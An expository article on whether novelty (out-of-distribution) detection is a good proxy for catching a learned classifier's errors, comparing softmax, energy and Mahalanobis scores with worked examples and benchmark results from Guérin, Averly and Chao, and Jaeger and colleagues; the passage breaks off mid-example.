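# Does an unfamiliar input mean a learned policy will act wrongly?

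## Novelty, error and the four ways they combine

A learned policy is a function from observations to actions, fitted to data by training. In a self-driving car, the observation might be a camera frame and the action a steering angle. The car runs the policy many times a second, and each action changes what the camera records next. An image classifier, the simplest case, receives one picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its output does not affect the next picture, so anyone with the correct labels can count its errors. The cleanest evidence about failure therefore comes from classifiers. A failure is a wrong label for a classifier or, for a policy that acts over many steps, an episode in which the policy does not complete its task or does harm.

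Learned systems often fail without any visible sign. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that returns confident answers on difficult cases it should flag for a doctor. Designers therefore add a monitor, a component that checks each input and can halt the system or call a person. Many monitors respond to unfamiliar inputs. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wrote that a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets scenes or objects absent from its training, and that a food classifier should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) wrote that such detection is useful because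 it lets a system "initiate a conservative fallback policy or defer to human judgment".

The reasoning is roughly that good results on held-out data give grounds for trusting a model on more data of the same kind, but no grounds for trusting it elsewhere. Novelty detection is also practical, because engineers rarely have a collection of the failures they want to prevent, but they always have the training set, which is all a novelty detector needs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes novelty detection as a proxy for the designer's real goal of catching the model's errors. How good a proxy it is depends on how often novelty and error coincide.

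### What counts as unfamiliar

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a distribution, a source that produces some inputs and answers more often than others. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that source and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, regardless of how the model responds to it.

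Inputs can become unfamiliar in two ways, which affect error very differently. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay valid. Under new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, the right answer is not among the model's possible outputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples from street scenes, where night-time images of familiar categories are a covariate shift and a bicycle is a new class for a system that has no such category. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use an imaginary classifier that sorts apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is still an ape, so the classifier can get it right, but it has no correct output for a meerkat or a house number.

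Under new-class shift, every output is wrong by definition. Novelty does not guarantee error under covariate shift. Much of covariate shift consists of changes in nuisance features, which are properties of the input that vary without changing the right answer, such as brightness or background. When a nuisance feature takes a value that never appeared in training, a model will keep giving right answers if it has learned to ignore that feature, but not if it relies on it.

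The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also partly a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ran a trained network on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. There is no clear brightness level at which the images leave the training distribution. If the line is drawn just below a factor of 2, the images at that factor count as unfamiliar, even though the network still labels four in five of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues add that, in the strictest sense, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. By convention, researchers usually treat the test split that came with the training data as familiar, and another dataset or a distorted copy of the test split as unfamiliar.

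### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor raises an alarm when an input's score crosses a threshold. If the purpose is to prevent failures, an alarm on an input that the model handles correctly is a false alarm, and a failure without an alarm is a miss. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Researchers in novelty detection commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test inputs raise no alarm, then count how many unfamiliar inputs also raise none.

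Researchers mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positive cases the monitor catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

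The experimenter can count either "unfamiliar" or "wrong" as positive, so one score on one set of inputs has two AUROCs, and a high AUROC for unfamiliarity does not entail a high one for error. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that the AUROC is not ideal when positives are much rarer than negatives, as errors usually are. In that case, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

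### Four common scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the softmax baseline takes the largest of them as the model's confidence:

confidence = maxᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low value triggers the alarm. The score depends on the model's decision, specifically on how far the winning class is ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues point out a weakness of this as a sign of novelty. When a classifier has a thousand classes, many of them look alike, and the probability spreads over several of them even for an ordinary picture. Confidence is then low because the exact class is hard to tell, although the image is perfectly familiar. They propose to skip the conversion to probabilities and use the largest logit itself,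 with the sign reversed so that high values mean novelty:

maximum logit score = −maxᵢ zᵢ

On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the change made almost no difference to the average AUROC for detecting novelty (0.902 against 0.901). For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.86.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses all the logits:

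E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

T is a constant called the temperature. When T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence, which is the baseline score, equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In an invented example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.9995. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 5 from each leaves that probability unchanged, but it raises the energy from about −10 to about −5. In a pair of real images that Liu and colleagues show, a familiar photograph gets a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an unfamiliar picture of a house number gets 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Over six unfamiliar datasets, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the softmax baseline let through 51% of the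 unfamiliar images and the energy score let through 33%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set the logits aside altogether. They run every training image through the network and record the output of the layer before the last, a list of numbers known as features, written h(x). They average the features within each class to get a class mean μₖ, and pool the spread around those means into a single covariance matrix S. A new input gets the score

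M(x) = maxₖ [ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) ]

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so that a step in a direction where they hardly vary counts as a long one. Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, again with 95% of familiar images passing. The softmax baseline caught 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance 55%. With two refinements, a small adjustment to each input and a weighted sum over several layers, the distance caught 96%.

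The Mahalanobis score depends only on where the input lies, not on how the last layer chooses between labels. Suppose a picture lies between the neighbouring clusters for cats and dogs, close to many training images. Its distance is small, its softmax confidence is low, and an error is quite likely. A picture far from all training data but deep on the cat side of every boundary has a large distance and high confidence, but we can't tell from either number whether "cat" is wrong.

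Energy and maximum logit are harder to classify as measures of novelty or error. Both were introduced as novelty scores, but they are computed from the same logits as the decision. Unlike softmax probabilities, they retain the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this level tracks how densely the training data cover the region around an input, because training lowers the energy of training inputs.

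In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores don't measure novelty. Uncertainty-based scores measure how uncertain a prediction is, and feature-based scores measure distance in feature space, but neither is the same as whether an input is OOD. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem in their analysis. This is a defect for detecting novelty, but it may be an advantage for detecting errors, because the model may well be wrong about a familiar image that gets a high uncertainty score.

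### A thousand inputs in four cells

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model's action can be right or wrong, so each input falls into one of four cells. The following counts are invented and describe a model that receives 1,000 inputs in use.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector would flag every unfamiliar input and no familiar one. For this model, it would raise 150 alarms. Ninety would be false alarms, because the model answered correctly, and 60 would be real errors. The model makes 110 errors in total, so the detector would miss the 50 that occur on familiar inputs.

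The model errs on 40% of unfamiliar inputs and about 6% of familiar ones, nearly a sevenfold difference, so novelty and error are strongly associated. But novelty is still a poor alarm for error, which the two rates alone can obscure. The model is more likely to be right than wrong on an unfamiliar input, since its error rate there is below one half. Familiar inputs are also so numerous that a 6% error rate among them produces almost as many errors as the 40% rate does among unfamiliar ones.

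The detector has an AUROC of 1 for identifying unfamiliar inputs, but the same alarms give an AUROC of only 0.72 for identifying the model's errors. Making the detector better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs cannot close that gap, because it already recognizes them perfectly. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. If the novelty score is unrelated to error among familiar inputs, catching half of the 50 missed errors means stopping about 425 more inputs, nearly all of which the model would have got right.

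The detector still has some value, since the error rate among the 850 inputs it lets through is 6%, compared with 11% without a monitor. Whether preventing 60 errors justifies 90 unnecessary stops depends on the consequences of a stop. A radiologist who takes a second look at a scan loses a minute, while a car that brakes on a motorway for an odd-looking lorry creates a new danger. Guérin and colleagues use the terms of dependable systems to say that rejecting right answers on unfamiliar inputs reduces availability, and accepting wrong answers on familiar inputs reduces safety. They propose scoring monitors directly on how well they detect the model's errors.

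The cell counts also depend on the kind of novelty. If every unfamiliar input belonged to a new class, the policy would be wrong on the 90 unfamiliar inputs it now gets right, and there would be no false alarms. The 50 errors on familiar inputs would remain, and no novelty detector could catch them. With a mild covariate shift, such as slightly brighter photographs, the policy might be right on nearly all 150 unfamiliar inputs, and almost every alarm would be false.

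### One score for two problems, and the split that followed

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the softmax baseline in 2016. They described detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as "two related problems" and tested the same score on both. For detecting errors on familiar test images, the AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. Results were similar for detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.95 for telling photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images and 0.91 for telling them from CIFAR-100 images. The probabilities themselves did not show how often the model was right. For example, the digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so ranking images by confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

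The choice of test data partly explains why these figures are so close, and why the two problems could seem nearly the same. Scenes, letters and random noise have no correct label among ten digits or ten kinds of object, so in these image tests any label given to an unfamiliar input was wrong.

In a speech experiment in the same paper, unfamiliar inputs caused few extra errors. The task was to identify the speech sound in each short frame of a recording, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed in background noise from airports, cars, restaurants and other places. The network's error rate was 29.69% on the clean test set and averaged 30.43% on the noisy recordings. The softmax baseline separated noisy from clean speech unevenly, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.94 depending on the noise. An added module, which used a reconstruction of the input and was trained on artificially noised examples, reached 0.95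 to 1.00. Hendrycks and Gimpel count this as a success because it may matter to know that an input is abnormal even when it does not cause many more errors. But the module would be a poor monitor for errors. The network classified about 70% of the noisy frames correctly, about the same share as of the clean ones, so even a perfect noise detector would have given almost no information about which frames were wrong.

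Later work mostly studied either misclassification or OOD detection. By 2022 Jaeger and colleagues found "largely separated research fields" with their own test data and measures, although nearly all stated the same aim of catching a classifier's failures. Misclassification studies tested almost exclusively on familiar data, and OOD detection studies tested on new classes, where the classifier cannot be right. Neither field paid much attention to covariate shift, the one setting in which a model can be right about an unfamiliar input. Jaeger and colleagues add that a monitor scores better on the usual OOD test if it accepts a familiar input, even when the classifier gets that input wrong. They recommend AURC, the error rate among accepted outputs averaged over all thresholds.

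The separation has also had a drawback for methods. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that techniques optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures. Some researchers are now bringing the two lines of research back together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and failure prediction as complementary parts of a classifier's reliability and presents SURE+, a classifier that combines advances from both.

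## A perfect novelty detector tested against a model's errors

The split between the two fields would matter little if a monitor that detects novelty well also caught a model's errors well. Guérin and colleagues tested this by assuming a perfect novelty detector, pairing it with a set of trained networks, and counting how many of the networks' errors it stopped. Because the detector never misjudges novelty, any error it lets through results from choosing novelty as the thing to detect.

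### The scope of a model

Write f(x) for the label that a network f gives to an input x, and Ω(x) for the right label. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of f as the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal monitor accepts every input inside the model's scope and rejects every input outside it. Approximating this monitor is called out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, which is another name for failure detection. A perfect novelty detector's decisions don't depend on the network f, so it would raise identical alarms for two networks trained on the same photographs, one accurate and one poor, even though their scopes differ.

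The same kind of monitor can serve both tasks. Engineers usually fit it to the training set, often using features taken from the network. The tasks differ in what the experimenter later counts as a success. Guérin and colleagues measure success by recall, the share of the network's errors that the monitor stops, and precision, the share of the monitor's alarms that fall on errors.

### The 54 scenarios

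The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Guérin and colleagues paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, and three were covariate shifts made by brightening, blurring or pixelating the test images. The last three were adversarial attacks, small changes to an image computed to make the network err. Testing the 27 pairings on two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

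The perfect detector needed no training because the experimenters knew which images came from the original test split. They marked those as accepted and all the others as rejected.

Even with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in a typical scenario a perfect novelty detector did not flag more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. Precision was 1 for new classes because the networks could not label those images correctly. It was much lower for the other two groups because the networks still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

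### Precision and recall from two accuracies

The size of these effects follows from two numbers, the network's accuracy a on familiar images and its accuracy b on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the test contains n images of each kind. The perfect detector raises n alarms, of which n(1 − b) fall on errors. The network makes n(1 − a) + n(1 − b) errors in all. The n cancels, which leaves

precision = 1 − b

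recall = (1 − b) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

For the brightened CIFAR-10 images, a is 0.937. The last row of the table adds new classes for the same network.

| Unfamiliar images | Accuracy b | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.76 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.88 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.91 |
| New classes | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

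The detector is perfect in every row, and only the network's accuracy changes. At factor 2, four in five alarms are false. Novelty still carries some information about error there, since rejecting a random half of the images would give a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.5.

The formula also shows that new classes are the best case for recall. If the sets are the same size and the network classifies even a few altered images correctly, recall must be lower than for new classes. The order of the three groups in the experiment therefore follows partly from arithmetic, and the experiment's contribution is to measure the gaps between them on common datasets.

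Using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images favors the detector, because its recall depends on the mix, although its precision does not. If familiar images outnumber unfamiliar ones by ten to one, recall falls to 0.24 at brightness factor 2 and to 0.61 for new classes, because a larger share of the errors occurs on familiar images. Even a perfect novelty detector therefore gives little protection to a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

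### Ranking and fitting real monitors

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, since engineers have to choose among imperfect detectors. They scored each monitor on how well it caught unfamiliar images and, separately, on how well it caught errors. Three were the softmax baseline, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. Two more applied the softmax and energy scores after ReAct, a step that clips unusually large values in the network's last layer. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It needs no threshold. The other five used the threshold with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Finding that threshold requires labels, so the results for those five are best cases.

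Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it did not stand out for unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the monitors were judged on errors. An engineer who relied on the usual OOD results could therefore pass over the monitor that detects the most errors. The statistical support is somewhat weaker than 54 scenarios suggest, because the test used to compare the monitors treats the scenarios as independent, but they share only six trained networks, one for each combination of three datasets and two architectures.

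Whether a monitor is meant to detect novelty or errors also affects how to fit it. The ResNet in the study mislabels 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. A novelty detector should accept those images because they are training data, but it makes little sense to fit an error detector to them as examples of safe input. They also tend to lie far from the rest of their class in feature space, so a few of them can stretch a box a long way. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out and refitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its mean recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision stayed at 0.68, although a paired test detected a very slight fall. The gain in recall is small compared with the variation between scenarios (a standard deviation of nearly 0.2), but it was consistent and requires only filtering the training set.

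### No agreed boundary for novelty

The perfect detector was possible only because the experimenters had decided in advance which images were unfamiliar. That decision is partly arbitrary, as the brightness example showed, and Guérin and colleagues consider several ways to make it less arbitrary.

One geometric standard could count an image as familiar if it lies between training images, meaning that some weighted average of them produces it. Nearly every test image would be unfamiliar by this standard. They cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new points almost never lie between old ones in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has.

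Another approach is to ask people. Wang and colleagues (2022) had two annotators judge which images were foreign to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept those on which both agreed. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network. Keeping only the agreed cases also removes the borderline images, where a rule for what counts as foreign is needed.

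A set of images could instead count as OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous once the level is set, but it can't classify a single image. It also depends on the network, so it doesn't make novelty a property of the data alone. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) declined to set a fixed boundary for their medical and industrial images. They argue that drawing one in advance would presuppose a perfect OOD detector.

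An experimenter needs only the right label to decide whether an output is wrong. That label is sometimes unclear. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and some ordinary photographs have no single right label. But these doubts affect only particular images, while the doubt about novelty affects the whole test.

### Two similar proposals

Averly and Chao (2023) arrived at nearly the same definition at about the same time in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They started from a disagreement over whether a detector should reject every image with covariate shift or accept them all. They point out that rejecting them all makes sense if the classifier gets every one wrong, and accepting them all makes sense if it gets every one right. Their "model-specific" rule is to accept an image if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and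 to reject it otherwise.

Results on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, show why the classifier matters. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the renditions correctly. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a method that learns from a large and varied collection of captioned images, got 60.6% right, and a larger CLIP model got 87.7%. A monitor that rejected all renditions would discard far more correct answers from the large CLIP model than from the standard network, although the images are the same.

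The better model also scored worse on the usual measure of novelty detection. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the softmax baseline let through 71.6% of the renditions for the standard ResNet-50 and 92.3% for the CLIP version. But given the CLIP model's accuracy, it must have correctly labelled more than half of the renditions that passed. When Averly and Chao scored monitors on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones on shifted images, the scores generally rose with the classifier's accuracy on those images.

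Training for novelty detection can even reduce that accuracy. Outlier exposure trains a model to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this training often made the model generalise worse under covariate shift.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes rejecting an input when the model's prediction differs from what a person would expect. It uses the test sets' human-made labels as that expectation, so although the idea could be broader, in practice it targets wrong labels, like the other two. Its detection error rate is the share of inputs on which a monitor either rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one.

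One of their comparisons shows how much the familiar images a network gets wrong can distort a ranking. They tested the softmax baseline and GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 with four new-class datasets. They measured the share of new-class images that passed when 95% of familiar images did. With the same unfamiliar images both times, softmax was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, and 16.55% better when only the correctly labelled ones did. This is probably because softmax gives low confidence to many familiar images that the network mislabels. To pass 95% of all familiar images, the threshold has to be low enough to admit some of these, and it then admits many unfamiliar ones too. Averly and Chao similarly found that all five of their scores rejected more new-class images when they set the threshold using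 only correctly labelled familiar images, and that softmax gained the most.

Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, Zhu and colleagues found no method that consistently beat the softmax baseline by a wide margin. Averly and Chao compared five scores and found that the softmax baseline was the best at catching errors on familiar images and generally the best on shifted ones, but no score was clearly best for new classes. A later study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), adopts the error-based definition because it avoids the ambiguity about what is OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, describes a gradual shift in OOD research from detecting new classes to detecting failures.

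### Missing labels, retraining and lucky answers

The most obvious objection to the error-based definition is that nobody supplies the right label while a system is running. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the study by Guérin and colleagues, calls the model scope "purely theoretical" for this reason. But evaluating a monitor with this definition requires labels only before deployment, and the common test sets have them. The need for labels still limits what the evaluation can establish, because recall measured on blurred and brightened photographs may not hold for a kind of shift that nobody has collected and labelled.

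Each retrained version of a network has its own scope, so engineers have to measure a monitor's performance again after every update. A novelty detector that uses only the images can stay as it is, but it will keep rejecting inputs that a better network has learned to handle. Many published novelty detectors use the network's own features or outputs, so engineers have to refit them as well.

Dario and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked only the image and raised an alarm if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges fell outside the usual range of the training images. The other applied the box method to the network outputs behind each detected runway, with boxes fitted only to correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images, first unaltered and then with added fog, noise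 and other corruptions. The table gives the share of wrong and right outputs that each monitor rejected, calculated from their results.

| Test images | Network's error rate | Image monitor: wrong / right rejected | Network monitor: wrong / right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
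| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor stopped every error on noisy images only because it rejected nearly all of those images. Within each row, it rejected right and wrong outputs at about the same rate, so its alarms were almost no help in predicting which images the network would get wrong. It was useful for telling conditions apart, because it raised far more alarms under heavy noise, where the network usually failed, than on unaltered images.

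On unaltered images, the network monitor caught as many errors as the other monitor, with fewer than half the false alarms. Under heavy noise it did worse than chance, possibly because it had nothing to inspect when the network failed to detect a runway. Dario and colleagues' more general explanation is that a monitor tied to the network suffers from the same disturbances. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the network monitor on the rest. The comparison used only one simple monitor of each kind, so the results don't show how well a better error detector would cope with noise.

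In medium fog, the image monitor rejected 79% of the images that the network had read correctly. Guérin and colleagues would count all of those rejections as false alarms. Dario and colleagues are more lenient, partly because such conditions are rare. They also define an operational design domain for landing, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, and it excludes fog. Under their framework, inputs outside that domain should never reach the network, so correct answers on them do not count as part of its scope.

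Such a rule makes sense because a single right answer on a strange input is weak evidence that the network can handle inputs of that kind. The answer may depend on a cue that happens to give the right result in that case. At brightness factor 4, the CIFAR-10 network is right 38% of the time, but few designers would want to act on those correct answers. But the rule brings back the problem of drawing a boundary. Dario and colleagues could check their training images against only part of the domain definition, the aircraft's position and attitude, and only 64% of the images met it.

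A monitor can avoid relying on luck by estimating how often the network errs on inputs of a given kind. A designer who tolerates an error rate of 25%, for example, would accept images at brightness factor 2 and reject them at factor 3, regardless of which individual answers were right. Estimating the error rate requires labelled examples of each kind of input. Without them, the error rate is unknown, but a designer may still want the system to stop on unfamiliar inputs because nobody has tested it on them.

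## The softmax baseline against novelty scores in the FD-Shifts benchmark

A designer who has no labelled examples of a shift can still use the classifier's softmax confidence, which requires no extra computation. Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare this baseline with novelty scores and other published confidence scores. They judged each score by how well it detected the classifier's errors on familiar images, shifted images whose labels stayed valid, and images from new classes. None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across all of these conditions.

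### Three pitfalls in earlier tests

Jaeger and colleagues first identify three faults in how earlier studies tested such scores. One is that separate fields used measures that don't allow a fair comparison. Misclassification studies usually report the AUROC for errors, which doesn't reflect how many errors the classifier makes. If a new training method makes a classifier fail, with very low confidence, on a hundred images it used to get right, the AUROC rises because the extra errors are easy to catch, but the system now stops on a hundred images it could have handled. This happened on a small scale in the benchmark with ConfidNet, a network trained to predict the classifier's errors. On CIFAR-100, it had a higher AUROC than softmax averaged over random dropout (0.889 against 0.875) but let through more errors overall, because dropout had also made the classifier more accurate.

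Studies of predictive uncertainty have a different problem, because their measures mix ranking with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. A monitor that stops the system when confidence falls below a threshold needs only a good ranking. Most of these measures also require class probabilities, so they don't work for novelty scores based on distance.

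The second pitfall is neglecting covariate shift. Researchers in OOD detection had started to test on "near" new classes, which resemble the training classes, but an unseen breed of a known animal is even closer to the training data. The third is using outlier detection as a stand-in for failure detection, which Guérin and colleagues also criticised.

### Datasets, shifts and scores

FD-Shifts uses six training sets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are small and well known. The other three are iWildCam (camera-trap photographs of animals), CAMELYON-17 (microscope images of tissue) and BREEDS-Entity-13 (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories).

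Jaeger and colleagues tested on three kinds of shift: corruptions, sub-class shifts and new classes. For corruptions, they used copies of the CIFAR test images with 15 types of damage at five intensities. In a sub-class shift, the images come from new sites or show unseen varieties of a known category. To create one from CIFAR-100, they trained a separate network on broad categories and held back one class from each, so a network that had learned "flowers" from four kinds of flower had to recognise a fifth. New classes came from another dataset, or from the 40% of a dataset's own classes that they had left out of training. They counted a shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as near, and a shift between either of them and images of house numbers as far.

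The shifts with valid labels affect accuracy by very different amounts. The accuracy of the benchmark's vision transformer, which was pretrained on ImageNet, fell from 97.9% to 75.9% on the unseen varieties in BREEDS and from 99.6% to 83.4% on the shifted tissue images. On the shifted camera-trap images, its accuracy was 74.0%, slightly higher than on the familiar ones (72.8%).

The benchmark compares 12 scores on convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and nine on the transformer. Several are variants of softmax confidence, such as the entropy of the class probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network 50 times with random parts switched off and combines the outputs. Three methods, including ConfidNet, need special training. The novelty scores are the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues tested the distance only on the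 transformer, because that combination had the best recent results in OOD detection.

### AURC with five predictions

The main measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Sort the n predictions from most to least confident. If the monitor accepts only the first k, its coverage is k/n and its risk is the error rate among those k:

risk(k) = (errors among the k most confident) / k

AURC = [risk(1) + risk(2) + … + risk(n)] / n

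When a classifier gets one of five predictions wrong, the AURC depends on where the wrong prediction ranks by confidence. If it is the least confident, the monitor accepts it only at full coverage, so the five risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.04. If it is the second most confident, the risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is about 0.26. The classifier is 80% accurate in both cases.

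AURC also depends on accuracy. A score that ranks predictions at random has an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate. A perfect ranking places every error below every right answer, but its AURC is still above zero because the monitor must accept the errors as coverage approaches 100%. For a classifier with accuracy a and a large test set, the lowest possible AURC is (1 − a) + a · ln a.

### Softmax confidence against Mahalanobis distance

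The table gives AURC (lower is better) times 1,000 for the transformers trained on CIFAR-100. The softmax and Mahalanobis columns are the benchmark's results, and the other two are calculated from the accuracies.

| Test images | Accuracy | Perfect ranking | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91.6% | 4 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 84 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 79.9% | 22 | 70.0 | 158 | 201 |
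| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 189 | 238 | 219 | 548 |

On familiar images, both scores are far better than chance, and softmax does better than Mahalanobis distance. The difference is largest on unseen sub-classes, where softmax closes 73% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking and Mahalanobis distance closes only 24%. Their AUROCs for detecting errors there are 0.82 and 0.58, so Mahalanobis distance is little better than chance. The network classified about four in five of these images correctly, although they show varieties it never saw and so seem the most natural case for a novelty alarm.

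With new classes the ranking reverses, although the gap is small. Both scores look bad in that row only because more than half of the test images have no right answer, so the lowest possible value is 189.

Softmax also beat the Mahalanobis distance on every other familiar test set and every other shift with valid labels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for example, the values were 9.8 for softmax and 16.0 for the Mahalanobis distance. The novelty scores won mostly on far new classes. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage disappears for near new classes, with one exception, but their results favor the Mahalanobis distance more than that suggests. On the transformer, it had the lowest AURC in three of the four near tests. It did much worse than softmax in the fourth, on unseen animal species, with 360 against 267. It also lost to softmax when the CIFAR networks were tested on house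 numbers, one of the farthest shifts in the benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance therefore tends to help with new classes, but how far those classes are from the familiar ones does not determine when it helps.

For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would reflect only the new classes. In the CIFAR-10 row, this leaves out roughly 750 familiar errors, and the monitor has to separate about 8,200 right answers from 10,000 images of new classes. Removing the errors is reasonable if the aim is to study new classes alone, and it corrects the older practice of scoring a monitor higher for accepting familiar errors. But a deployed system would face both kinds of error, and the Mahalanobis distance is the weaker score for familiar ones. Its lead in the last row is therefore probably larger than it would be in use.

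The benchmark also bears on whether novelty needs its own kind of uncertainty. Theorists distinguish uncertainty that comes from ambiguous data from uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, and Monte Carlo dropout offers a measure for each. Expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the 50 outputs, should reflect ambiguity. Mutual information, which rises when the 50 outputs disagree, should reflect a lack of training data and so work best on new classes. But when convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.90, lower than the 0.96 for expected entropy. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that these measures can't distinguish the two types of uncertainty.

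Even when a score ranks images well, a threshold for accepting them must still be chosen. In a test on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues used held-out familiar images to find a threshold that should keep the error rate among accepted images below 15%. The error rate stayed below 15% on other familiar images but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more heavily. The softmax baseline would have the same problem, because a shift can change the error rate at a given confidence even if the ranking stays good.

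### Why distance can rank errors the wrong way round

An invented example with two clusters puts numbers on the earlier contrast between a picture on the border of cats and dogs and one deep on the cat side. Two classes are equally common. The points of one scatter around the centre (2, 0) and those of the other around (−2, 0), with a variance of one in every direction. The best classifier looks only at the first coordinate, x₁, and chooses the right-hand class when it is positive. Its confidence is

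confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−4|x₁|))

Because the variance is one in every direction, the Mahalanobis distance is here the ordinary distance to the nearer centre.

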